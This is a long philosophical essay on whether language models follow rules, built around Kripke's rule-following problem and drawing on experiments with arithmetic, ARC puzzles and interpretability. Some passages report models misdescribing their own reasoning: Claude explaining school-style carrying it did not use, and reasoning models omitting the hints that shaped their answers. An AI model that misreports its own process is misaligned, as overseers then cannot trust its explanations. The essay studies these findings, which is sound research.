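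The preference for simple rules is also unreliable. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models descriptions of invented categories with some facts missing, and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. A typical failure is to propose "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" where "all rodents are mammals" would cover both. On the easiest problems with one missing fact, the models gave the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. On harder problems they often explained every observation but missed the simplest explanation. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 were more accurate, but they too found the simplest explanation less often than they explained the observations. The models wrote out these hypotheses, so the results are indirect evidence about which rule a model extends from demonstrations. Loo and colleagues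 point out that people may not strongly prefer short rules either, and that people's accuracy on their task is compatible with long, roundabout rules like those GPT-4 stated.

Even if a model reliably preferred simple rules, that would tell us only which rule it extends. Kripke objects that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only once we know what would make each of them true. The simplicity of "she meant plus" does not make it true. A user who enjoys puzzles might write the two sums with the bent rule in mind, and then 126 would be a sensible guess but not the answer the user wanted.

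A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to state it. In a language with a single word for the bent rule, the add-one rule would need an exception for numbers from 57 upwards. Switching programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest program for a rule by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed 20 bits.

### Addition beyond the trained length

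Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models, with a model's training data in place of the woman's past sums. Success on new test cases, even unusual ones, only adds to the finite record.

Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that a training objective might give a model a disposition that covers new cases, but the sceptic can ask why it is a disposition to add and not to "quadd". Another, from learning theory, is that a learner can assume all the numbers in a sequence are positive until a negative one turns up, and so has to revise that assumption at most once. Barman and colleagues answer that this depends on "positive" keeping its meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic denies.

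Their addition experiments fine-tuned models on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. The table gives the share of answers that were completely right.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | ordinary | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | number features | 98% | 27% | 0.1% |
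| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| | number features | 98.5% | 73% | 10% |
| | column positions | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | ordinary | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| | number features | 99% | 34% | 8% |

"Number features" add information about each number's value to the model's input and train its internal states to encode things like carries. "Column positions" mark which digits belong in the same column. With ordinary training, GPT-2 and OPT-125M got only 30% and 36% of sums right even at the lengths they had trained on, so their failure on longer sums is little evidence of which rule they learned.

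Barman and colleagues also used a simple classifier to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state. The classifier was right 13% of the time after ordinary training, barely above chance, and 85% of the time with the number features. Even with those features, the model's accuracy on longer sums collapsed.

Two further remedies were tested on a different task, judging whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first negative number helped with short and medium sequences but not with long ones. Training small transformers to write out each step of the scan let them handle longer sequences, but they still failed beyond a certain length.

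The column positions are the most revealing remedy because they raised accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34% without providing a method for carrying. Much of the original failure was therefore probably due to trouble lining up digits. The decline from 92% to 73% to 34% also looks more like the gradual loss that Barman and colleagues would accept from a system with the right rule.

The claim that the quus problem predicts the collapse in accuracy on long sums is mistaken, because Kripke's argument applies equally to a model that adds perfectly at every length tested. Nor does a collapse show that a model had learned a rule like quus, since its wrong answers need not fit any rule. The experiments are ordinary evidence about how far a model extends what it has learned, and they do not help settle the question of correctness.

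### Forming a rule and applying it again

Barman and colleagues propose testing for abstraction (forming a general function from a particular case) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output) instead of ordinary accuracy. They tested ten open models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million weights to Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, but did not run every test on every model.

The main test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the formula (a − b − c)d and then apply its own formula to a matching problem about ceramic blanks. Qwen3-8B got 90% of the second problems right when it solved them directly, and Qwen3-32B got 92%. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 72% and 87%.

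With numbers of up to thirteen digits, those last scores fell to 30% and 44%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59% to 2%. This drop is weaker evidence about abstraction than it seems, because the models mainly had trouble calculating with very long numbers. They still wrote the formulas about as well as before, and Qwen3-32B did little better (45%) when it was given the variables' values and solved the problem without writing a formula.

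In 500 geometry problems, the prompt stated the rule and the model had to apply it and answer yes or no. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 69%. For OLMo-2-32B, the figures were 57% and 18%. The correct answer was "yes" for half the problems, so guessing could account for many of the right answers that lacked a sound derivation.

In the test of recursion, the prompt contained a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and an instruction to record every step. As the numbers grew from five to thirty-five digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82% to zero. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. In one case its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer of 96,460. It evidently had another way of adding, so a correct answer did not show that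 it had used the procedure in the prompt. Even so, at thirty-five digits it was more accurate with the procedure (39%) than when asked only for the sum (26%).

Tests like these are more informative than a bare score because they distinguish having a formula from being able to use it. But they do not resolve Kripke's sceptical problem, because a formula is another general instruction, and the sceptic can ask what makes its minus sign mean subtraction.

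### From training to prompts, and to current models

Most of this evidence concerns rules that a model learned in training or received as an instruction. Only one of the tests included worked examples in the prompt, and it used 190 simple addition and subtraction problems. With no examples, Qwen3-8B got 90% of the numerical answers right but only 65% of the formulas. Five examples raised its formula score to 76%. They raised the formula score of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights from 0.5% to 46%, although that model still got only 20% of the numerical answers right. The examples probably taught it what form the formula should take, since a formula counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

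A direct test for the running example would use demonstrations with only small numbers and then ask for sums of larger ones. The closest result so far comes from Li and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o got 49% of lists right when no demonstration was close to the query. That is worse than with close demonstrations, but well above zero.

The ten models are also unrepresentative of current ones. They all came out in 2024 or 2025, none has more than 70 billion weights, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The scores may therefore reflect the limits of small models without a scratchpad or calculator more than those of language models in general. The argument that finite success does not establish a rule doesn't depend on the scores, so better models will not refute it.

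### Is the problem any worse for models than for people?

Kripke's own example is a person, so one could reply that his argument shows nothing special about models. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that the argument relies only on features of content, not on features of whatever has the content. If it works, it works against anything that means or represents something, so nobody can use it to deny that models follow rules while assuming that people do.

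The reply is right about the sceptical argument, but it doesn't show that models follow rules. If the sceptic can't be answered, people and models have the same problem, but an answer may rely on something that only people have. Barman and colleagues suggest that people differ from models because other speakers continue to correct them, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. *Asymmetric Communication* likewise holds that no fact about an isolated system settles what counts as continuing correctly. These claims are part of a particular answer to the sceptic and need their own defence.

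The experimental question is easier to investigate in models because researchers can look inside them. If a model followed the bent rule, some part of it would have to respond to whether a number is below 57. Researchers could search for such a step in Gemma-2, where they have already traced the "+ 1", and so get evidence about "68 + 57 =" without testing more sums. But Kripke argued that even a complete description of a machine leaves open which of its outputs are errors. A component that began to return 5 for large numbers could be broken or working correctly, depending on what it is supposed to do.

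## Whether the rule a model states is the rule it uses

If asked to explain why it answered 12 to the prompt about sums, a chatbot may well reply that "+" here means "add the two numbers, then add one". Many people would credit a system with following a rule if it could state the rule, apply it to new cases and correct its own mistakes in applying it. These abilities usually go together in people, but language models often have some without the others. The chatbot may therefore state the add-one rule correctly without having used it to produce the 12.

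### Stating a rule and then applying it

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose up to five candidate rules from a few examples. A separate program then applied each candidate to the examples. GPT-4 received the best candidate and the examples that rule had failed on, and could revise it over up to three rounds. Either the program or GPT-4 then applied the finished rule to new cases. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the new cases without stating any rule.

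The table gives the share of tasks in which every new case came out right.

| Task | GPT-4 answers directly | GPT-4 applies its own rule | A program applies GPT-4's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects set off a machine | 28% | 47% | 59% |
| Translating invented commands | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Changing lists of numbers | 40% | 50% | 61% |
| Changing small grids | 14% | 5% | 15% |

The gap is widest for the invented commands, where GPT-4's rules were good enough for a program to complete 85% of the tasks, but GPT-4 completed none by applying the rules itself. Qiu and colleagues take this to show that the model doesn't understand its own rules.

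GPT-4 did better than its score of zero suggests. Each of these tasks had ten new cases, and GPT-4 got 68% of the individual cases right. At that rate, it would get all ten right only about 2% of the time. The rules also formed a small grammar that one has to apply repeatedly to its own results, and a person without pen and paper would probably lose track too. But asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help with the commands, and it lowered the score on the machine task from 47% to 25%.

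GPT-4 got 33% of the individual small grids right when it answered directly, but a program applying its stated rules got only 19% right. At least some of the direct answers must therefore have come from something other than the rules GPT-4 stated.

A model can also apply a rule it cannot state. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) tests for this with rules such as "contains a digit" and "contains a French word". After sorting texts by one of these rules, the model has to pick the rule from a list or put it into words. GPT-3 did poorly at this after fine-tuning on the sorting task. The paper suggests, but does not test, that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier on top of the model's final internal state, and that the model would have no way to describe this classifier. The state a few-shot prompt creates, such as a function vector,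 might be equally hard for a model to report.

However, failing to state a rule is weak evidence of not following it. Most native English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus" but could not state the rule they are following.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of finding a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Only an exact match counts as correct. For a language model, each puzzle is a few-shot prompt in which the digits 0 to 9 usually stand for the colours.

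In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 such problems built around ideas like "inside and outside". They asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether the rule was the one the designers intended, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or one that didn't fit them.

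In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude Sonnet 4 stated correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid in the test.

| | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
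|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with 7% for people. Counting only the rules that the judges could classify raises the human figure to 9%. The comparison is also uneven because people saw coloured pictures, while the models got numbers. The pictures didn't show that one colour had a higher code than another. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

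These results are better evidence of which rule a model adopts than of whether it follows one. An unintended rule that fits all the demonstrations is still a rule, and it is wrong only because the designers intended another, as with the bent rule for sums. Of o3's *incorrect* grids, 52% also came with a rule of this kind. Its grids matched its stated rules in 98% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. In most of these errors, therefore, o3 had correctly applied the rule it stated.

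A close match between rule and grid does not show that the rule produced the grid. The model gave both in the same response, so it could have worked out the grid first and then found a description for it. o3 did 48 of the problems three times each. Its grids were all right or all wrong on 81% of these problems, but its rules all fell into the same category on only 54%. Some of this variation may come from the judges, who agreed with each other on about 85% of rules, but o3 may also have used different rules on different runs.

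When the problems were shown as pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but got only 29% of the grids right. It had often misread the picture. In those cases it was more like a pupil who knows the add-one rule but miscounts than one who has the wrong rule.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested each rule on ten new grids to measure consistency. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen always either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, it would get all ten right in 63% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent of one another, it would do so in about 1%. The actual figure is between the two. Mistakes in applying the right rule could account for much of the gap, since a model that has the right rule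 but gets one grid in ten wrong on average will get all ten right in only 35% of those puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar internal states even when their rules differed in other ways. These states therefore contain information about the kind of change a puzzle requires, whatever rule the model states. The similarities don't establish that the models use this information to produce their answers. Testing that would require an experiment that alters the internal states.

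### Scores on the latest versions

Newer versions of ARC are harder, but scores on them have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in this year's contest solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same effort setting, and 99.9% at a lower one, with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The result was a record in September 2026. Faisal reports 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,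 with the same kind of software.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote down the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This makes it much less plausible that current models succeed on such tests only by relying on resemblance to earlier examples. The jump from 62.7% to 98.6% suggests that many of the failures came from losing track of earlier work rather than from being unable to find the rules. But the score depends only on what the model does in the game, so we can't tell from it whether the model used its written rules to choose its moves.

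### Correcting a rule that fails

Some ARC systems use stated rules to solve tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of a language model write each puzzle's rule as a program and test it. A further stage inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tests its guesses a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. Its weights stay fixed during play. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards.

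When a computer runs the model's program and submits the result, the stated rule is the rule in use, at least for the system as a whole. Running the program can also give the model feedback on where its rule departs from the demonstrations. It is still unclear how the model arrived at the program and whether it could have found those mismatches without running it.

Qiu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without a program to check its rules, so it revised them using only its own feedback. It got 32% of tasks completely right for the machine, 0% for the commands, 52% for the lists and 9% for the grids. All four figures were lower than with the program, and the researchers concluded that outside feedback is essential.

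However, removing the program changed two things, because GPT-4 now had to apply the final rule as well as check it. A fairer baseline is GPT-4 applying rules that the program had checked, which scored 47%, 0%, 50% and 5%. Against that baseline, outside checking helped with the machine. It also helped with the commands when measured by individual cases: GPT-4 got 68% right with outside checking and 46% without. On lists and grids, GPT-4 did slightly better with the rules it had checked itself. Much of the apparent failure of self-correction was therefore a failure to apply rules.

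GPT-4 also tended to correct a rule by adding an exception to it. Its first rule for one task was to remove every 2 from a list. When that failed, it changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Such exceptions make the rule fit the examples again, but they can leave the model with something like the bent rule. If the first guess was entirely wrong, adding exceptions rarely led to the right rule.

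Changing a rule to fit the examples is also different from changing an answer to fit a rule. A pupil who writes 13 and then corrects it to 12 keeps the add-one rule and changes the answer. One could test a model for this by showing it the two demonstrations with its own answer of 11 and asking whether the answer is consistent with them. One would also have to ask about 12, since a model that changes any answer a user questions is not correcting its answers to fit a rule.

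### Adding by one method and describing another

A language model can misdescribe the method it uses. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two pathways worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached this answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

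The model's explanation probably differs from its method because it learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. People's explanations in the training text describe carrying, so a model trained to predict that text learns to describe carrying, however it adds internally.

Other models also add by methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, roughly as one would turn the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The paper illustrates this with the question of which month is six months after August.

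The models may still be following the rule of addition. A rule like a + b + 1 determines which answers are right but not how to compute them, so a person with an abacus and a person with a pencil can both follow it. Claude's false report was about its method. Gemma-2 computes the ordinary sum before adding one, so the report "I added the numbers and then added one" would be roughly true of it, even if its account of how it added them was false.

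Some of the methods that models use only approximate the rule. Baeumel (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied four language models that write the answer to a sum from left to right, so they must predict any carry. They did this by looking only one digit ahead. For the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model adds 1 and 2 and checks only the 4 and the 5 for a carry. Because these make 9, it predicts no carry and writes 3, but the carry from 7 + 5 makes the correct answer 402.

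This shortcut could easily go unnoticed in a test score, because it would get about 95% of three-digit sums right. It fails when the middle pair of digits adds up to 9 and the last pair produces a carry. With random digits, the first happens a tenth of the time and the second a little less than half the time. Baeumel found the shortcut by checking that the errors occurred where one digit of lookahead isn't enough. A model with this shortcut that claims to carry digits in the usual way has also misdescribed something that affects its answers.

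### Judging the process instead of the score

Yuanshan Li argues in *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* that scores are a poor test of rule-following. OpenAI's o1-mini could multiply two four-digit numbers perfectly, but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass a multiplication exam. Nobody gives children the longer problems, and most people would make mistakes or lose patience with them. So if we credit the child with knowing how to multiply but not o1-mini, their scores can't be the reason.

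Li suggests that the difference lies in the written working. When a child writes out the right procedure, which applies to numbers of any length, we conclude that she has learned multiplication even if she makes a few slips. A model's score alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The researcher Yuntian Deng fine-tuned GPT-2, a far weaker model than o1-mini, to almost perfect accuracy at multiplication, but that accuracy doesn't show how the network multiplies.

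A model can be asked to show its working too, but Li doubts that this would serve the same purpose, because written reasoning is "essentially more output from the LM". Li compares this to Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts every statement of a rule of inference but never draws the conclusion. A model might likewise produce text agreeing with each correction to its reasoning and still make the same mistake. Li therefore looks to the study of networks' internal workings, which seemed limited to relatively simple networks and problems when Li wrote. The work on Claude, Gemma-2 and Llama has since gone further, though it mostly concerns short, simple tasks.

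Li's doubt about written reasoning is justified but goes too far. The steps are output, but the model also takes them in as context when it produces the next token. If it writes "8 + 3 = 11, and one more is", the 11 can help it produce the 12, much as writing down a carried digit helps a child add. We can test whether it did by changing the 11 to 14 and seeing whether the model then writes 15.

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer in prompts. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Written steps can even contradict the answer, as Qwen3-32B's once did in the addition tests by Barman and colleagues.

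### People also misdescribe their reasoning

A defender of rule-following in models can reply that people also give false reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody spontaneously gave its position as a reason. If people can follow rules despite false reports like these, Claude should be able to follow rules despite a false report about carrying digits.

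The reply works for Claude's report. An adult who adds 36 and 59 at a glance might well describe carrying the 1 if asked, and we wouldn't conclude that the adult wasn't adding. The reply works less well as a general comparison, because the shoppers were explaining a preference rather than a calculation. People who work through a sum on paper can usually describe what they did fairly accurately, so a pupil who reports carrying the 1 has normally carried it.

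The reply also weakens a model's statements as evidence that it follows a rule. If a false report is weak evidence because reports are unreliable, a true one is weak evidence too. A model that answers 12 and correctly explains "add the two numbers, then add one" may have produced the explanation by rereading the demonstrations, as an onlooker could. The experiment in which Ye and colleagues removed the "+ 1" from Gemma-2's answers is better evidence of how the model produced them, because it didn't depend on what the model said about its rule.

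## Whether the examples set a standard of the model's own

The answer 11 is the model's own mistake, and not just a disappointment to its user, only if something about the model makes 11 a failure. This might be, for example, how training shaped the model or how it uses the demonstrations. Many people think that nothing about a language model could make 11 a failure in this sense.

### The deflationary argument

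*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that a model's false statements are wrong only under a reader's interpretation. If a model outputs "the earth is flat", readers call it wrong because they compare it with the facts. A false sentence in Wikipedia is likewise "only misrepresenting via us". To be wrong "by its own lights", a system has to be wrong without an outside interpreter. By its own lights, a model that outputs a false but probable continuation is predicting tokens well.

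For task rules, the argument runs like this:

1. A system has a standard of its own only if its training or design makes some of its outputs failures.
2. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
3. So an output is a failure by the model's own standard only if it is a bad prediction.
4. Any other standard, such as the add-one rule, belongs to the user.

The argument is deflationary because it does not dispute the model's behaviour, only the claim that the model could get the task wrong. It still allows for errors of prediction. A reader of the dialogue suggests that no other kind of error is needed, because an internal state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will expect to see a horse when a torch comes on. Similarly, a network that treats "1 + 3 = 5" as a typing error will predict 19 after "7 + 12 =", and will be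 wrong when the text continues with 20. This is a real error even if no user judges it, but it is an error in predicting the text rather than in doing the task.

### Doing more than predicting

People often shorten the second premise to "it only predicts tokens". This commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe, because it treats the training objective as a full account of what the trained system does.

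The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point by comparing models with people. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Children learn to add partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but they are still adding. Similarly, Gemma-2 answers the add-one sums by working out the ordinary sum and adding one, which the description "it predicts a token" leaves out.

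The charge is fair, but it does not refute the deflationary argument, which is about standards. A system can do things that are not its function. Hearts make a thumping noise, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. A model could therefore add numbers even if its training gave it no standard except prediction. The comparison with evolution is also incomplete. Nobody thinks a sum is right because it helps someone reproduce, so the human standard for sums must have a more direct source than natural selection, presumably learning and teaching, and a model would need a more direct source too.

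### How selection could set a standard

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised 2025, published in a journal 2026) that training can give a model a standard of its own. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without an interpreter's help, and add that this would not amount to understanding.

First, according to the selected-effects theory, the function of a thing is the effect that historically explains why it still exists. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so kept their owners alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the selection can be natural selection or some similar process, and many philosophers count learning as one.

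Second, anything with a function can malfunction. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, so its stopping is a failure, not just a change.

Third, internal states can have the function of carrying information. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because the rest of the brain could use that information. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, they respond where there is no edge, and so misrepresent the scene, whatever an observer thinks.

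Fourth, training is a form of selection, because it keeps the internal states that improve a network's outputs.

Fifth, a proximate function can serve an ultimate one. A heart circulates blood by contracting. A model's proximate function is to predict tokens, and its ultimate function is whatever training selected it to achieve by predicting them, such as giving true answers. If this is right, the deflationary argument goes wrong at its third step, because "its function is to predict tokens" does not rule out a further function.

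The fifth premise fits some kinds of training better than others. When developers reward true answers, the model produces tokens as a means to truth. In pre-training, truth is instead a means to predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only to predict moves in records of Othello, a board game. Its internal states came to encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When the researchers flipped a square in these states, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the network predict moves, so tracking was the means and prediction was the end.

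A function that serves prediction can still set a standard. A heart valve helps the heart to pump by preventing blood from flowing back, and a leaking valve is defective even if the heart pumps enough. But in a language model such a standard is subordinate to prediction, because training would have favoured a less accurate picture of the board if it had led to better predictions.

### The argument from post-training

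The stronger of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two arguments concerns models that developers have tuned to human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of responses and pick the one with fewer falsehoods, and the developers then adjust the weights to make the preferred responses more probable. The internal states that survive this process do so partly because they help the model give true answers. Helping it do so is then their function, even if the model often gets its facts wrong, because something can have a function and perform it badly.

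However, truth is the wrong norm for the prompt about sums, because "8 + 3 = 11" is true and "8 + 3 = 12" is false, unless one reads "+" as the demonstrations suggest. Helpfulness, or doing what the user evidently wants, favours 12. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness, and possibly even training on instructions alone, can establish functions in the same way. If so, 11 can be a post-trained model's own mistake, provided that its training rewarded going along with patterns like this one. If its training had mainly rewarded correcting people's arithmetic, 12 would be the mistake instead.

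The philosopher Grindrod (2024), whom they quote, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, when pre-training explains most of what makes models impressive. They reply that what makes outputs meaningful and what makes them impressive are separate questions, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states and an impressive output can lack meaning. The reply seems right, because a small change can set a new standard, as when one line added to the rules of a game turns a legal move into a foul. The procedure has also become less marginal. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog that fine-tuning is increasingly central to what models can do.

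A more serious problem is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that internal states represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the judges all share a false belief, training favours the states that reproduce it. Similarly, a judge who glanced at the two odd sums and missed the pattern would prefer 11. So post-training may set the standard "what the judges approve of", which agrees with the add-one rule only when the judges notice the pattern.

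### The argument from in-context learning

Post-training could at most give a model a general standard, such as doing the user's task. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a standard for a particular task can arise while the model is reading the prompt. The argument goes as follows:

1. Ordinary text contains a huge range of implicit tasks, from completing a grammatical pattern to recalling a fact or solving a problem. Pre-training on it is therefore a kind of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. An outer loop adjusts the weights, and an inner loop applies them to whatever task comes up. The inner loop is the forward pass, a single run of the network over the text.
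2. When the text contains demonstrations, the forward pass can work out the task from them and construct an internal objective that captures it. The support for this is later work by von Oswald and colleagues, who found that transformers trained to predict sequences develop gradient-based learning procedures in the forward pass.
3. If the task concerns something outside language, the internal objective may do so too.
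4. Optimizing this objective should select the patterns of activity that make a correct answer more likely.
5. By the theory of functions, those patterns then have the function of serving the task, and they malfunction when they lead to an answer that fails it.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) used prompts with a few demonstrations to teach models to turn colour words into codes for amounts of red, green and blue. "Cyan" becomes [0, 100, 100], which means no red and full green and blue. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this experiment as their example of a task outside language, and point out that success at it depends on how the world is, in this case on what colour cyan is.

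The example does not cleanly separate the task from the text, because a model could have learned the pairs from the many tables of colour codes on the web. Swapping the red and green values in every demonstration would separate them. The right code for cyan would then be [100, 0, 100], which an ordinary table lists as magenta, so the demonstrations would have set the standard, as they do in the prompt about sums.

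The third step isn't needed for the prompt about sums. Coelho Mollo and Millière need an objective that concerns something outside language because they want to show that models can refer to things. For the question of rules, an objective other than predicting this particular text would be enough, so it doesn't matter whether arithmetic is about the world.

They make the argument cautiously, with a "may" or a "should" at each important step. In their Brains Blog post, they describe the whole case from pre-training as more tentative than the one from fine-tuning, and they do not mention in-context learning. Millière and Buckner also call the case from pre-training more speculative.

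### Is anything selected in a forward pass?

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Natural selection gives hearts their function because animals whose hearts work better leave more descendants. A forward pass seems to involve no such selection. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, and no rival states are produced and discarded.

One answer is that training doesn't involve rival networks either, since gradient descent adjusts a single network. Even a critic of the argument, Cojocariu (2026), accepts in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that there is genuine selection in training. If the same procedure ran inside a forward pass, it would be arbitrary to call it selection during training but mere computation during the forward pass.

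But the procedure is not always the same. The small model in von Oswald and colleagues' theory predicts the ordinary sum plus b. If b moves from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.75 over several layers, each new value replaces the previous one because that one left an error, which is reasonably close to selection. A single layer, however, gets the result of one step from a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs, and no trial value of b appears in the formula. A network could also subtract the ordinary sums, 4 and 19, from the demonstrated answers, 5 and 20, and average the differences. All of these methods can arrive at b = 1 and the answer 12. It would be strange if 11 were a mistake by a deep network's own standard but not by a shallow one's, merely because the deep network reached its value of b in stages.

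A further difficulty is that the value b = 1 could be selected only for fitting the demonstrations. The heart's pumping explains why there are still hearts, but a correct answer to the query cannot explain why the network has b = 1, because that value is in place before the network answers. The value's function would then be to fit "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", and the bent rule, which gives 5 once a number reaches 57, fits those just as well.

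Millière and Buckner mention a forward-looking theory of Buckner's, on which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction tends to make it a better indicator of over time. The value of b should then match the value that further demonstrations would push it towards. The theory suits a state that exists only for the length of a prompt, but it makes the standard depend on which demonstrations would come next, and usually there are no further demonstrations.

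### If models do not use gradient descent

There is only weak evidence that models trained on ordinary text carry out gradient descent in the forward pass. The second step of the argument relies on this claim, so the argument might fail.

The argument would need repair, but it might not fail. It requires something inside the network that depends on fit with the demonstrations and then guides the answer. The Bayesian account could supply this, and in one respect supplies it better, because its candidate rules are rivals. The add-one rule gains its share of the probability at the expense of ordinary addition. Biologists use an equation of the same form as Bayes' rule for competing types in a population, with reproductive success in place of predictive success. But this counts as selection only if the network contains something that corresponds to those shares, as the small networks of Gibson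 and colleagues did. If Bayes' rule merely describes the output probabilities, it gives no internal state a function.

The argument does fail if the demonstrations only help the network recognize a familiar task. A prompt with three English words and their French translations calls up an ability that training produced. Any function of that ability predates the prompt, so the demonstrations would only determine which existing standard applies.

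### Demonstrations or earlier training?

A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière helps separate the two possible sources. They imagine an untrained network whose random initial weights happen to match exactly those of a fully trained model. They call it Swamp LLM, after a philosophical story in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a perfect copy of a man. In their view, it has no functions, at least to begin with, so there is no principled way to sort its outputs into successes and failures. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give it functions.

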